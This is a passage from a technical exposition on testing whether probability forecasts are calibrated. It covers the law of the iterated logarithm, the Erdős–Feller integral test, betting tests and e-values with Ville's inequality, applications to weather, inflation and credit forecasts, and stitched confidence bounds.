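Hall and Heyde (1976), in *On a unified approach to the law of the iterated logarithm*, explain why V_t is a natural scale. A martingale can be represented as a Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a random walk, observed at a series of random times. Under suitable conditions, the ratio of those times to V_t tends to 1, so V_t approximates the time elapsed in the Brownian motion. It grows slowly when the forecasts are confident. The conditions mainly rule out single errors that are too large compared with √V_t. A forecast error never exceeds 1, so the conditions hold whenever V_t grows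 without limit.

### Why the law holds

The proof has two halves. To show that S_t crosses a slightly raised curve only finitely often, take a number r just above 1 and divide the record at the times when V_t passes r, r², r³ and so on. Suppose S_t crosses (1 + ε)√(2V_t log log V_t) somewhere between r^k and r^(k+1). Then its maximum up to the end of that stretch must exceed the height of the curve at the start. Standard bounds on the maximum of a martingale give this a probability of at most roughly

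exp(−(1 + ε)² log log r^k / r),

which is a constant times k^(−(1+ε)²/r). As long as r is smaller than (1 + ε)², the exponent is beyond −1 and the probabilities have a finite sum. The Borel–Cantelli lemma states that if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. So only finitely many stretches contain a crossing.

The proof that S_t crosses a slightly lowered curve infinitely often uses a large r instead, so that each stretch contains nearly all the variance accumulated up to its end. The change in S_t over the kth stretch exceeds (1 − ε)√(2V_t log log V_t) with probability about k^(−(1−ε)²r/(r−1)), apart from smaller factors. For large enough r, the exponent is between −1 and 0, so these probabilities have an infinite sum. By a second part of the lemma, infinitely many events happen if they are independent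 and their probabilities have an infinite sum. For a martingale, the proof uses a version with probabilities conditional on the past. The error from earlier stretches can't cancel these large changes, because it is at most about 1/√r of the height of the curve.

### The integral test

The law leaves open what happens on the curve itself and very close to it. A sharper theorem covers these cases. Suppose the tester draws a boundary at √V_t ψ(V_t), where ψ is a threshold in standard deviations that never decreases. Whether a perfect forecaster crosses it infinitely often depends on the integral

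I(ψ) = ∫ ψ(v) e^(−ψ(v)²/2) dv/v, taken from 1 to infinity.

With probability 1, the forecaster crosses the boundary only finitely many times if I(ψ) is finite, and infinitely many times if I(ψ) is infinite.

In the integral, the factor dv/v measures time in doublings, and the rest, ψe^(−ψ²/2), is roughly proportional to the rate at which new crossings begin. So I(ψ), like the rough count above, reflects how many separate crossings to expect over the whole stream, and is roughly proportional to that number. With a constant threshold, each doubling adds the same amount, so the integral is infinite, which agrees with the false-alarm rate tending to 100%.

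For ψ = √(2 log log v), the factor e^(−ψ²/2) equals 1/log v. Substituting u = log log v turns the integral into ∫√(2u) du, which is infinite. A perfect forecaster will therefore cross the law's curve infinitely often.

To find out how much the tester has to add, let ψ² = 2(log log v + c log log log v). The same substitution gives, for large u, roughly

√2 ∫ u^(1/2 − c) du,

which is finite only if c is greater than 3/2. The rough count alone would have suggested a coefficient of 1. The other half comes from the factor ψ in front of the exponential.

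At exactly 3/2 the integral is still infinite, and the next correction decides the matter. Continuing in this way gives the refined boundary

√(2V_t(log log V_t + (3/2) log log log V_t + log log log log V_t + …)),

in which every later term has a coefficient of 1. If the tester stops at any of those later terms and raises its coefficient slightly above 1, a perfect forecaster crosses finitely often. With a coefficient of exactly 1 on the last term, the crossings never end.

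Erdős published these terms for the fair coin in *On the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (1942). He wrote them outside the square root, where the coefficients are half as large, so 3/2 appears as 3/4. He also reported that Kolmogorov had the integral criterion earlier, since a 1937 book by Paul Lévy states it without proof. In *A game-theoretic proof of Erdős-Feller-Kolmogorov-Petrowsky law of the iterated logarithm* (2014), Sasai, Miyabe and Takemura credit Erdős with the first complete proof for the coin, Feller with the generalisation to other variables, and Petrowsky with the result for Brownian motion. In *The multiply iterated law of the iterated logarithm* (2026), Balsubramani obtains the same coefficients from a betting game.

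Strassen and later authors extended the test to martingales. Sasai, Miyabe and Takemura (2015), in *Erdős-Feller-Kolmogorov-Petrowsky law of the iterated logarithm for self-normalized martingales*, proved a version that replaces V_t with the sum of the squared errors, (Y_1 − p_1)² + … + (Y_t − p_t)². This sum also depends on the outcomes, whereas V_t depends only on the forecasts. For a perfect forecaster, the ratio of the two sums tends to 1 if V_t grows without limit.

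The integral test also shows that there is no strictest tolerance. If the integral for a boundary is finite, it stays finite when the integrand is multiplied by a factor that grows to infinity slowly enough. So for any boundary that a perfect forecaster crosses only finitely often, there is another slightly closer to zero with the same property. The refined boundary is the limit of the permitted tolerances but is not itself permitted.

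### Three meanings of surviving for ever

A tester might mean any of three things by saying that a perfect forecaster survives an endless test.

The forecaster might fail some checks but eventually stop failing. The integral test gives the exact condition on the tolerance for this to happen. But the tester never learns which failure is the last.

With probability 1, the forecaster also stays within some multiple of the curve at every check, but the multiple depends on the run. This follows from the law, because the ratio of |S_t| to √(2V_t log log V_t) has a finite lim sup, so its largest value over the whole run is finite (with log log V_t replaced by 1 at the start, when it is too small or undefined). A curve that grows more slowly than √(V_t log log V_t) can't have this property. No single multiple works for every run, because a fair coin that starts with 40 heads in a row reaches 4.5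 times the curve, and a long enough opening streak exceeds any multiple the tester chooses.

Finally, the forecaster might have a probability of at least 1 − α of never failing a check, which is the standard suited to constant checking. The law doesn't guarantee this, but it does rule out some tolerances. If the integral is infinite, a perfect forecaster will cross the boundary with probability 1, so using the boundary as an alarm line gives a false-alarm rate of 100%.

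If the integral is finite, the forecaster will cross the line only finitely often, so the probability of any crossing after time T falls to zero as T grows. Each stream therefore has a starting time T after which that probability is below 5%. The law doesn't give the size of T, which could be a thousand or a trillion. It also applies to each stream separately, whereas a tester who doesn't know what the forecasts will be needs one line that works for all streams. Finite-time bounds, which a later section covers, provide such lines.

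### The curve in numbers

For forecasts of 50%, V_t is t/4, and the average error |S_t|/t on the law's curve is about 0.5√(2 log log t)/√t. This formula uses log log t instead of log log(t/4), which makes no difference in the limit. The tolerance for a single check at the 5% level is 0.98/√t. The table also shows the curve with the 3/2 term added.

| Forecasts of 50% (t) | Single check at 5% | Law's curve | Law's curve with the 3/2 term |
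|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 8.7 points | 10.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.98 points | 1.05 points | 1.31 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.098 points | 0.115 points | 0.143 points |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0031 points | 0.0039 points | 0.0048 points |

At 100 forecasts, the law's curve is narrower than the tolerance for a single check. It becomes wider only near t = 920, where √(2 log log t) reaches 1.96. A tester who rejected every forecaster outside the curve would reject about 8% of perfect forecasters with a single check at t = 100. If the tester also checked after every later outcome, the total would reach roughly three-quarters by the billionth forecast, by the normal approximation. The rest would fail eventually, because a perfect forecaster crosses this curve infinitely often.

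The position of the curve is also partly arbitrary, because the law only restricts what happens in the limit. Keeping log log(t/4) instead of log log t still satisfies the law, but it moves the point where the curve overtakes the single-check tolerance from about 920 forecasts to about 3,700. For forecasts of 99%, log log V_t isn't positive until about the 275th forecast.

At a billion forecasts, adding the 3/2 term widens the curve by about a quarter, so a term that affects whether crossings eventually stop can also have a visible effect on real records. The next term, log log log log t, is only 0.10 there, and adding it to a bracket that already totals 4.7 widens the curve by about 1%. Yet its coefficient determines whether a perfect forecaster crosses the curve finitely or infinitely often.

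*Sequential Nonparametric Testing with the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (2015) tested alarm lines of this kind, with an allowance for the intended false-alarm rate, on simulated coins. The share of false alarms was still rising at the end of the simulation when the constant multiplying the iterated logarithm inside the root was 2, as in the law. Raising the constant to 2.2, which lifts that part of the line by about 5%, kept the share below half the intended rate at every level tested. The paper extrapolates that this line would hold up to about 7 × 10^10 tosses, which is longer than almost any real stream, but a simulation can't show that it holds for ever.

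### When the forecasts become nearly certain

The law and the integral test require V_t to grow without limit, which it doesn't do if the forecasts approach 0% or 100% fast enough. Suppose the forecaster gives the first event a probability of 1/4, the next 1/9, then 1/16, and so on. V_t never exceeds 0.57, slightly more than two fair coin tosses would contribute, so log log V_t is never defined. If the forecasts are correct, the probability that none of the events ever happens is one half, and the expected total number of events is 0.64. With probability 1, the events stop at some point and S_t settles at a finite value. In terms of Hall and Heyde's Brownian motion, the clock never gets past a certain time.

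The average error of such a forecaster shrinks like 1/t, much faster than the law's curve for coin tosses. A tester can still catch false certainty. If the events in this example actually happened one time in a thousand, a million forecasts would produce about 1,000 events, whereas a perfect forecaster would have expected fewer than one. But if the forecasts are roughly right and the events stop, later outcomes add almost no evidence, however long the stream continues.

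The law still applies, though only barely, if the forecasts converge to certainty more slowly. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, V_t grows like log t. After a billion forecasts V_t is about 20, so S_t is typically 4 or 5 events away from zero, while the law's curve is at about 6.6.

Switching from coin tosses to near-certainties, which can spoil a single Z test, can also spoil a test that uses the law's curve. During the coin tosses, S_t will cross the curve at some point with probability 1. If the switch comes at the first crossing, and the probabilities of the later events add up to a tiny amount, the forecaster will almost certainly fail every later check, although every forecast was correct. The law doesn't apply here, because V_t stays finite. If the test instead uses a line that a perfect forecaster has at most a 5% chance of ever crossing, the same trick can work in no more than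 5% of runs.

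## Betting against the forecaster with e-values

A tester who checks after every outcome can still guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate by betting against the forecaster. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets at the odds implied by the forecaster's probabilities. If those probabilities are right, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence that they are wrong.

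### The game of Forecaster, Sceptic and Reality

*Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) describes a game with three players. In each round, Forecaster states a probability p_t that an event will happen. Sceptic, the tester, then buys tickets that cost p_t each and pay 1 if the event happens, or sells them, which counts as buying a negative number. Finally Reality, which stands for whatever determines the outcomes, supplies the outcome Y_t. A ticket gains 1 − p_t if the event happens and loses p_t if it doesn't, so its profit is Y_t − p_t.

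Sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and may never make a bet that could end in debt. Without this rule, Sceptic could recover any loss by borrowing for ever larger bets. Let W_t be the wealth after t rounds, and suppose Sceptic buys λ_t tickets for each unit of current wealth. Then

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(Y_t − p_t)),

so the wealth after t rounds is the product of all the factors 1 + λ_s(Y_s − p_s) up to that point.

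Sceptic must choose λ_t before seeing Y_t. If the event doesn't happen, the factor is 1 − λ_t p_t, so λ_t can't be above 1/p_t. If the event happens, the factor is 1 + λ_t(1 − p_t), so λ_t can't be below −1/(1 − p_t). For a forecast of 80%, the permitted range is from −5 to 1.25. At either end of the range, Sceptic loses everything if the bet fails and has nothing left for later rounds. Values between −1 and 1 are permitted whatever the forecast.

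λ_t can depend on p_t, on earlier forecasts and outcomes, and on any other information available before the outcome. This freedom matters most when testing slices. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) points out that the game works even if Forecaster has no joint probability distribution for the outcomes and chooses each probability only when it is due. *Defensive forecasting* treats Sceptic's wealth as a running measure of how badly Forecaster has done.

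### Why a wealth of 20 is grounds for rejection

Suppose Forecaster is perfect. Just before outcome t, the values of W_{t−1}, λ_t and p_t are settled, and Y_t has expected value p_t. Hence

E[W_t | past] = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(p_t − p_t)) = W_{t−1}.

Wealth is therefore a martingale, and its expected value stays at 1 however Sceptic bets. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecaster is calibrated, so W_t is an e-value at every t. An e-value is rarely large. For example, it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, because otherwise those cases alone would push its expected value above 1.

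This argument covers one date chosen in advance. Ville's inequality, from 1939, covers the whole stream:

P(W_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

To prove it, let Sceptic stop betting once wealth reaches 1/α. Setting every later λ_t to zero is a permitted strategy, so the expected wealth after n rounds is still 1. In every run that reached the target by round n, Sceptic still holds at least 1/α. The probability of such a run therefore can't exceed α. This holds for every n, so it also holds for an endless stream.

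A tester who wants a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore reject the forecaster when wealth reaches 20, or 100 for a 1% rate. The guarantee holds even if the tester checks the wealth after every outcome, stops early, or continues past the planned end. A later fall in wealth doesn't undo a rejection, because the inequality applies to the highest wealth reached. One divided by that maximum is a p-value that the tester can calculate at any time.

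### Stated 80%, true 75%

The rule controls false alarms but leaves the choice of bet to Sceptic. Suppose Sceptic thinks the probability is q instead of p. The corresponding bet is λ = (q − p)/(p(1 − p)), which multiplies wealth by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. Each factor is Sceptic's probability for the actual outcome divided by Forecaster's. Wealth is then a likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is Sceptic's lead over Forecaster on the logarithmic score. Henzi, Puke, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*, note that every permitted λ corresponds to some q between 0 and 1, so any bet against a forecaster amounts to a rival forecast.

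If the true probability is θ, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

θ log(q/p) + (1 − θ) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

per forecast. This is largest when q = θ. The maximum is the relative entropy of θ with respect to p, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

If a forecaster always says 80% about events that happen 75% of the time, a bettor who knows this sets q = 0.75, which means λ = −0.3125. Wealth falls by 6.25% whenever the event happens and rises by 25% whenever it doesn't. Log wealth grows by an average of 0.75 log 0.9375 + 0.25 log 1.25, or about 0.0074 per forecast. For wealth to reach 20, log wealth must grow by log 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 406 forecasts at this rate.

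| Stated | True | Growth per forecast | Forecasts to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.0050 | 598 |
| 80% | 75% | 0.0074 | 406 |
| 80% | 78% | 0.0012 | 2,455 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.0207 | 145 |
| 99% | 94% | 0.0588 | 51 |

For a small bias d, the growth is about d²/(2p(1 − p)), so halving the bias roughly quadruples the wait. *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs* (Orabona, 2026) cites a lower bound for any test with a lifetime false-alarm rate of α: the average number of observations before it rejects is at least log(1/α) divided by the best growth rate. The figure of 406 is therefore not specific to this bet.

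The wait varies widely between streams. By a normal approximation, half the bettors in the 80%/75% example reach 20 within about 320 forecasts, while one in ten needs more than 800. The average is slightly above 406, because wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. The jump can't take wealth above 25, so a perfect forecaster's lifetime risk of rejection is between 4% and 5%, close to the 5% upper bound from Ville's inequality.

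A fixed-sample test is still more powerful at its planned sample size. If the tester plans for exactly 400 forecasts and knows that the forecaster can only err by overstating, a one-sided Z test at the 5% level detects the 5-point bias about 79% of the time. The bettor's wealth reaches 20 at some point during those 400 forecasts about 62% of the time, and it takes roughly 600 forecasts to have an 80% chance of reaching it. If the tester looks only at the final wealth after 400 forecasts, the detection rate drops to 49%. That version also rejects a perfect forecaster only about 0.6% of the time, because it gives up power for protection against repeated looks that it never takes.

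Betting too much is worse than betting too little. With q = 0.775, half the right distance from 80%, the bettor keeps about three-quarters of the best growth rate. With q = 0.70, twice the right distance, the bettor keeps only a sixth. With q = 0.69, the growth rate is negative, so wealth tends to zero even though the bettor is right about the direction of the forecaster's error. Expected wealth still rises by 3.4% per forecast, but a few very lucky runs produce the entire rise. A tester who wants to reach 20 reliably should therefore maximise the expected logarithm of wealth rather than its expected value.

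### Betting when the true probability is unknown

A real tester doesn't know the size of the bias and often doesn't know its direction. One solution is to divide the starting capital among several bets and let each part grow or shrink separately. The total is a weighted average of wealth processes, so its expected value is still 1 if the forecaster is perfect.

Sceptic needs more forecasts when less of the capital starts on a good bet. Suppose Sceptic divides the money equally among ten values of q, one of which is 75%. The tenth on 75% has to grow 200-fold to bring the total to 20 by itself, which takes about 718 forecasts at the average rate instead of 406. Vovk and Shafer warn that averaging too many strategies has little practical use. The average capital tends to infinity whenever one strategy's capital does, but more slowly.

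Sceptic can also spread the capital evenly over all values of q from 0 to 1. Against a forecaster who always says 80%, this is the same as betting each time on q = (r + 1)/(n + 2), where r is the number of events in the n outcomes so far. That formula is the correct forecast for the coin of unknown bias, so Sceptic learns the frequency from the record while betting. If the event keeps happening 75% of the time, wealth reaches 20 after about 850 forecasts, roughly twice as many as a bettor who knew the probability from the start would need.

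For very small biases, the way Sceptic spreads the capital matters more. Orabona shows that the even spread can need arbitrarily many times as long as the best mixtures, because it puts too little money on tiny bets. The best mixtures concentrate capital near λ = 0. As α becomes small, their average wait approaches

(log(1/α) + log log(1/|λ*|)) / growth rate,

where λ* is the bet that Sceptic would make with full knowledge, and the second term counts only when it is positive. Orabona also proves that no valid test can improve on this formula across the whole range of small biases.

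When a forecaster says 50% and the truth is 49.9%, an informed bettor needs about 1.5 million forecasts to detect the error, and the even spread needs about 5.2 million. A mixture with more capital on tiny bets, which Orabona takes from earlier work by Herbert Robbins, needs about 3.9 million. The mixture has little advantage in the 80%/75% example, where it needs roughly 800 forecasts and the even spread needs 850.

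Many published tests use a single adaptive bet instead of a mixture. Before each outcome, the tester estimates the forecaster's error from the earlier record and bets that it will continue. This is valid because the estimate uses no future outcomes, but without safeguards the tester can lose everything. For example, if the event happens in each of the first three rounds, a tester who sets q to the observed frequency, 1, loses all their wealth the first time the event doesn't happen. Arnold and colleagues wait for ten observations before betting, and for the methods that could lose everything, they keep a fraction 1/t of the wealth out of the bet at step t.

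### Ville's theorem and the law of the iterated logarithm

Ville also proved that betting can detect any probability-zero violation of probability theory. Suppose Forecaster takes each p_t from a probability distribution over infinite sequences of outcomes that gives every finite sequence a positive probability. Then an event E has probability zero exactly when Sceptic has a strategy whose wealth tends to infinity whenever E happens. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) calls this a gambling interpretation of probability-zero events.

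One direction follows from Ville's inequality. If wealth tends to infinity whenever E happens, it passes 1/α for every α > 0, so the probability of E is at most α for every α > 0 and must be zero.

For the other direction, suppose E has probability zero. For each k = 1, 2, 3, …, Sceptic can list finite opening sequences so that every sequence in E begins with one of them, while the total probability of the list is at most 2^(−k). Sceptic buys a claim that pays 1 if the stream begins with any entry on the list. The claim's fair price is the probability that it will pay, given the outcomes so far, and Sceptic can reproduce that price by betting at Forecaster's odds. The claims together cost at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, which is the starting capital. If E happens, every claim eventually pays, so Sceptic's wealth grows without limit.

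The law of the iterated logarithm holds with probability 1, so some bettor's capital grows without limit whenever it fails. For forecasts of 50%, the mixture that puts more capital on tiny bets achieves this when the cumulative error is too large. Suppose S_t keeps returning to a level above (1 + ε)√(2V_t log log V_t). Each time it does, a bettor who had used the constant bet λ = S_t/V_t from the start would hold about exp(S_t²/(2V_t)), which is at least (log V_t)^((1+ε)²). Ignoring smaller factors, the mixture put roughly 1/log V_t of its starting capital on bets of about that size, so it holds at least about (log V_t)^((1+ε)² − 1), which has no upper limit.

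So once the error passes the law's curve, the right bet wins more than the bettor loses by not knowing that bet beforehand. But the winnings grow very slowly. After a billion forecasts of 50%, an error 1.5 times the height of the curve leaves the mixture with only about 4 units, far below the 20 required for a rejection.

The theorem also implies that betting can catch faults that calibration misses. Vovk and Shafer recall that Ville used the law of the iterated logarithm against Richard von Mises, who had defined randomness by the frequencies in a sequence and in selected subsequences. A sequence can meet all of von Mises's conditions and still violate the law, for example by approaching the right frequency too regularly. A tester who checks only whether frequencies converge would accept such a sequence, but a suitable bettor would become infinitely rich. The theorem applies to outcomes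 that don't depend on the bets. A forecaster who knows Sceptic's strategy in advance can sometimes keep Sceptic from winning without knowing the true probabilities.

### Betting against whole predictive distributions

Weather and economic forecasters often issue a full distribution for a quantity instead of one probability for an event. Arnold and colleagues reduce each forecast and outcome to a single number, the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the observed one. If a forecast gave a 90% chance of at most 12 degrees and the temperature was 12, the PIT is 0.9. When the forecasts are calibrated and each outcome arrives before the next forecast, the PITs are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1.

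A bet is now a density on the interval from 0 to 1, and each observed PIT multiplies wealth by the density's height at that point. The average height is 1, so expected wealth again stays constant if the forecaster is calibrated. Arnold and colleagues estimate the density from earlier PITs, either by fitting a beta distribution, a two-parameter family that can represent bias and wrong spread, or by kernel estimation, which doesn't assume a particular shape.

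The simulations drew outcomes from a standard normal distribution, and the forecasts were normal distributions with errors of various sizes in the centre and the spread. Each record had 360 forecasts, and the paper reports rejection rates over 5,000 records at the 5% level. The fixed-sample comparison was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative frequencies. It detected biased forecasts more often than the e-values did, but the e-values were better at detecting a wrong spread. The beta method was generally more powerful than the kernel method, though its advantage was smaller on longer records.

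In these results, the bettor could stop as soon as wealth reached 20. When Arnold and colleagues looked only at the final e-value, it rejected less often than the classical tests. In the 80%/75% example, counting only the final wealth likewise reduces the bettor's power from 62% to 49%.

Their case study used forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rainfall at 22 German weather stations, made 24, 48 and 72 hours ahead. They corrected the raw forecasts with statistical models fitted to data up to 2008, then tested more than 1,800 daily forecasts per station, using the first 366 only to learn the shape of the errors. At Schwerin, the e-value for the 24-hour wind forecasts exceeded 10^7 at the end of 2011 but was close to zero by March 2014. The histogram of PITs for the whole period looked almost flat. The forecasts had been biased throughout, but the bias changed direction at the end of 2011,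 and the bettor then lost money by still betting on the old direction.

The rejection at Schwerin stands even though the bettor's wealth later collapsed. It also holds after correcting for the number of tests. The study covered 198 combinations of station, variable and lead time, and 198 chances of one in ten million add up to about 0.002%. But the collapse shows a weakness of adaptive bets. If the bias had changed direction before wealth reached the threshold, this bettor could have missed the bias.

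The e-values also show when a fault occurs. Evidence against the 24-hour temperature forecasts for the North Sea island of Helgoland built up mostly between January and June each year, because the forecasts were biased only in those months. Arnold and colleagues suggest that a better correction would allow for this pattern.

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied the same test to monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, with an e-value of 100 as the threshold. One of their models, a dynamic factor model, summarises many economic series in a few common factors. For its one-month forecasts of euro area inflation, the e-value stayed near 1 until late 2022, then rose to about 10^7 because the forecasts had been too narrow during the surge in inflation. However, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov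 test on the full record gave a p-value of 0.815. For the United States, the same model's e-value reached about 10^4 in the 1990s, when the forecasts were too wide. They were too narrow in the early 2000s, and the full-sample p-value was 0.97.

The fixed-sample test sometimes rejected when the e-values did not, mostly at longer horizons. For year-ahead euro-area forecasts from a rolling average, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value was 0.01 while the e-value stayed flat. The e-value method loses power when outcomes arrive late, because the record has to be divided into separate sequences. But the classical p-value is hard to trust here, because it assumes independent PITs, and year-ahead forecasts made every month cover overlapping periods. A disagreement at long horizons could therefore mean that the e-values missed a fault or that the classical test raised a false alarm.

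### A betting version of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test is the usual calibration check for yes-or-no predictions in medicine. It sorts the forecasts into bins, commonly ten with equal numbers of forecasts, and counts events and non-events in each. It then adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over all the counts and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution. The result can depend heavily on how the tester draws the bins.

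Henzi and colleagues replace the bins with a bet. They split the record at random into two halves and use one half to estimate the true frequency of events as a function of the stated probability, assuming only that this curve never falls. For each forecast p in the other half, they read q off the curve and bet on it against p, then multiply the factors from all the bets. They repeat this over many random splits and average the results. The final number is still an e-value because an average of e-values is also an e-value. The test is for a finished record of fixed length, so it doesn't use Ville's inequality.

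The simulations measured false alarms on records of 1,024 to 8,192 forecasts, with 1,000 simulated records of each length. The classical test rejected calibrated forecasts 4.5% to 6.2% of the time, close to its nominal 5%. The betting version, with a threshold of 20, rejected them at most 1.0% of the time. A low rate is normal when the tester checks wealth only at the end, as in the 80%/75% example, where it was 0.6%.

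To measure power, Henzi and colleagues fitted a model with linear log-odds to data whose true log-odds were curved. The classical test detected this fault more often than the betting version did. They attribute the gap to using half the record to estimate q and to errors in that estimate. The errors matter more, because a bettor who knew the true probabilities had about as much power as the classical test. The betting version detected slight faults reliably on records of more than 2,000 forecasts and was clearly weaker on shorter ones.

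Its advantage shows in a study of 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan in 2005, about 22% of whom defaulted. Henzi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 12,000 of them and tested its predictions on 6,000 others. Both tests rejected calibration, with an e-value of 7 × 10^28. They then used the remaining 12,000 to correct the predictions and tested again. The classical test gave p-values from 0.00 to 0.91 across 80 reasonable ways of drawing the bins, so an analyst's choice of bins could have decided whether it rejected.

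The e-value for the corrected predictions was 20.04, just over the threshold. With 10,000 random splits, nearly all repetitions gave e-values between 16 and 27, so whether the test rejects can still depend on the random seed. But this range is far narrower than the range of classical p-values, and every value in it suggests moderate evidence against calibration.

Henzi and colleagues don't regard the lower power as a problem, because analysts often apply the classical test to very large datasets, where it rejects even models that are calibrated well enough for practical use. That defence doesn't extend to the AI forecasting contests of 2026, because the longest record in the earlier comparison had 1,502 questions, and the betting version has little power at that size.

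## Setting a tolerance that holds at every moment

The betting test rejects a forecaster when the tester's wealth reaches 20. Many testers would rather know how large an average error to accept after t forecasts. They can find out by choosing bets that make their wealth depend on the outcomes only through the cumulative error S_t, then solving for the S_t at which their wealth reaches 20.

### One bet gives a straight line

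Suppose Sceptic always bets on a rival forecast whose odds are e^η times the forecaster's. With η = 0.17, for example, the rival says 54% whenever the forecaster says 50%. A negative η bets that events happen less often than stated. After t forecasts, Sceptic's wealth is

exp(ηS_t − K_t(η)), where K_t(η) is the sum of log(1 − p_s + p_s e^η) − ηp_s over the first t forecasts.

K_t(η), the term subtracted from ηS_t in the exponent of the wealth, depends only on the forecasts. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded variables, each forecast adds at most η²/8 to K_t(η). Wealth is therefore at least exp(ηS_t − η²v/2), where v = t/4. If every forecast is 50%, v equals V_t.

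For positive η, this lower bound equals 1/α when S_t equals

log(1/α)/η + ηv/2.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that a perfect forecaster ever reaches that level, which is a straight line in v, is at most α. To catch errors in both directions, the tester draws one line above zero and its mirror image below, each with α = 0.025. With η = 0.17, the lines allow an average error of 24 points after 100 forecasts and 4.3 points after 1,000. After that, the tolerance shrinks much more slowly. It never falls below 2.1 points, because the second term grows in proportion to t, so a forecaster with a constant bias of 2 points could pass for ever.

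### Averaging over bets of every size

To catch small biases eventually, Sceptic needs some money on small bets. A convenient choice is to spread the starting capital over all values of η according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/v_0. The average wealth is then at least

∫ exp(ηS − η²v/2) × √(v_0/2π) × exp(−v_0η²/2) dη.

The exponents combine into ηS − η²(v + v_0)/2. Completing the square turns this into S²/(2(v + v_0)) minus a term that integrates like a normal density, so the integral equals

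√(v_0/(v + v_0)) × exp(S²/(2(v + v_0))).

Setting this equal to 1/α and solving for S gives the alarm line

|S_t| = √((v + v_0) × log((v + v_0)/(α²v_0))).

Since v is proportional to t, the tolerance for |S_t|/t shrinks like √(log t / t). Statisticians have known this boundary since Herbert Robbins's work in 1970. It limits S_t in both directions because the normal distribution gives weight to both positive and negative η.

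The tester still has to choose v_0, which determines when the line is tightest. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact rule, which for α = 0.05 sets v_0 to the target value of v divided by about 8.2. A tester who cares most about the 1,000th forecast, where v is 250, sets v_0 to about 30. The line is then 3.0 standard deviations from zero at the target, compared with 1.96 for a single check. It is at 3.6 standard deviations when the record is a hundred times longer than the target, and at 3.8 when it is ten times shorter. Setting the target too late therefore loosens the line more than setting it too early, and Howard and colleagues recommend a low target when the length of the record is uncertain.

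### Stitching

A normal mixture doesn't reach the √(log log t / t) rate of the law of the iterated logarithm, because it puts too little money on the tiny bets that matter late in the stream. After t forecasts the useful bets are roughly 1/√t in size, and their share of the starting capital also shrinks like 1/√t. Sceptic's winnings on those bets have to make up for that factor of √t before total wealth can reach 1/α.

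With stitching, the tester instead cuts the stream into stretches, with stretch k running from time 2^k to 2^(k+1). Each stretch gets its own straight line and its own part of α. If the part for stretch k is proportional to 1/(k + 1)^1.4, the parts have a finite sum, so the tester can scale them to add up to α. The probability that a perfect forecaster ever crosses any of the lines is then at most α.

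Within each stretch, the tester picks the η whose line is lowest at the geometric midpoint. A line with false-alarm probability a can be no lower than √(2v log(1/a)) at any given v. The chosen line meets this bound at the midpoint and is only 1.5% above it at both ends of the stretch. Stretch k gets a share of α that makes log(1/a) equal to log(1/α) + 1.4 log(k + 1) plus a constant. Since k is about log t / log 2, the term 1.4 log(k + 1) is about 1.4 log log t plus another constant. A smooth curve just above all the lines gives a tolerance of order √(log log t / t).

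For errors with a scale of 1, which means that they behave no worse than standard normal variables, Howard and colleagues state the result as

|average error| < 1.7 × √((log log(2t) + 0.72 log(10.4/α))/t) for all t, with probability at least 1 − α.

The choices above give constants of 1.699, 0.714 and 10.38. The published formula rounds all three up, so the guarantee still holds. Forecast errors vary over a range of length 1 and have a scale of at most 0.5, so a calibration test can halve the whole expression.

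| Forecasts near 50% (t) | Single check at 5% | Normal mixture tuned for t = 1,000 | Stitched bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 19 points | 20 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 4.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.98 points | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 100,000 | 0.31 points | 0.56 points | 0.68 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.098 points | 0.19 points | 0.22 points |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0031 points | 0.0074 points | 0.0071 points |

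The stitched bound is a little over twice as wide as the tolerance for a single check, and the ratio hardly changes between a hundred forecasts and a billion. So a tester who roughly doubles the tolerance can check after every outcome, indefinitely. The number of forecasts needed to detect a bias grows by a larger factor. A constant bias of 3 points near 50% reaches the single-check tolerance after about 1,070 forecasts, the normal mixture's bound after 2,650 and the stitched bound after 4,900.

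The stitched bound has the better rate, but the normal mixture in the table is tighter from about the 85th forecast to about the 100 millionth. Stitching reserves a large part of α for the distant future, which with these settings means 24% for forecasts after the first million, including 20% for those after the first billion.

### Confident forecasts

The tolerances in the table are valid for any forecasts, but they are far too loose for confident ones. A forecast of 99% adds 0.0099 to V_t but 0.25 to the bound t/4, so the tester can set a much tighter tolerance by using V_t instead.

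For small η the cost of a bet is close to η²V_t/2, but it can be noticeably higher for confident forecasts. When Sceptic bets against a 99% forecast with η = −1, the cost is 0.0070 and the approximation gives 0.0050. A tester who puts V_t into the normal-mixture formula therefore credits Sceptic with too much wealth. Howard and colleagues simulated a similar shortcut, with an estimated variance, on events that happen 1% of the time, and the false-alarm rate exceeded the intended level.

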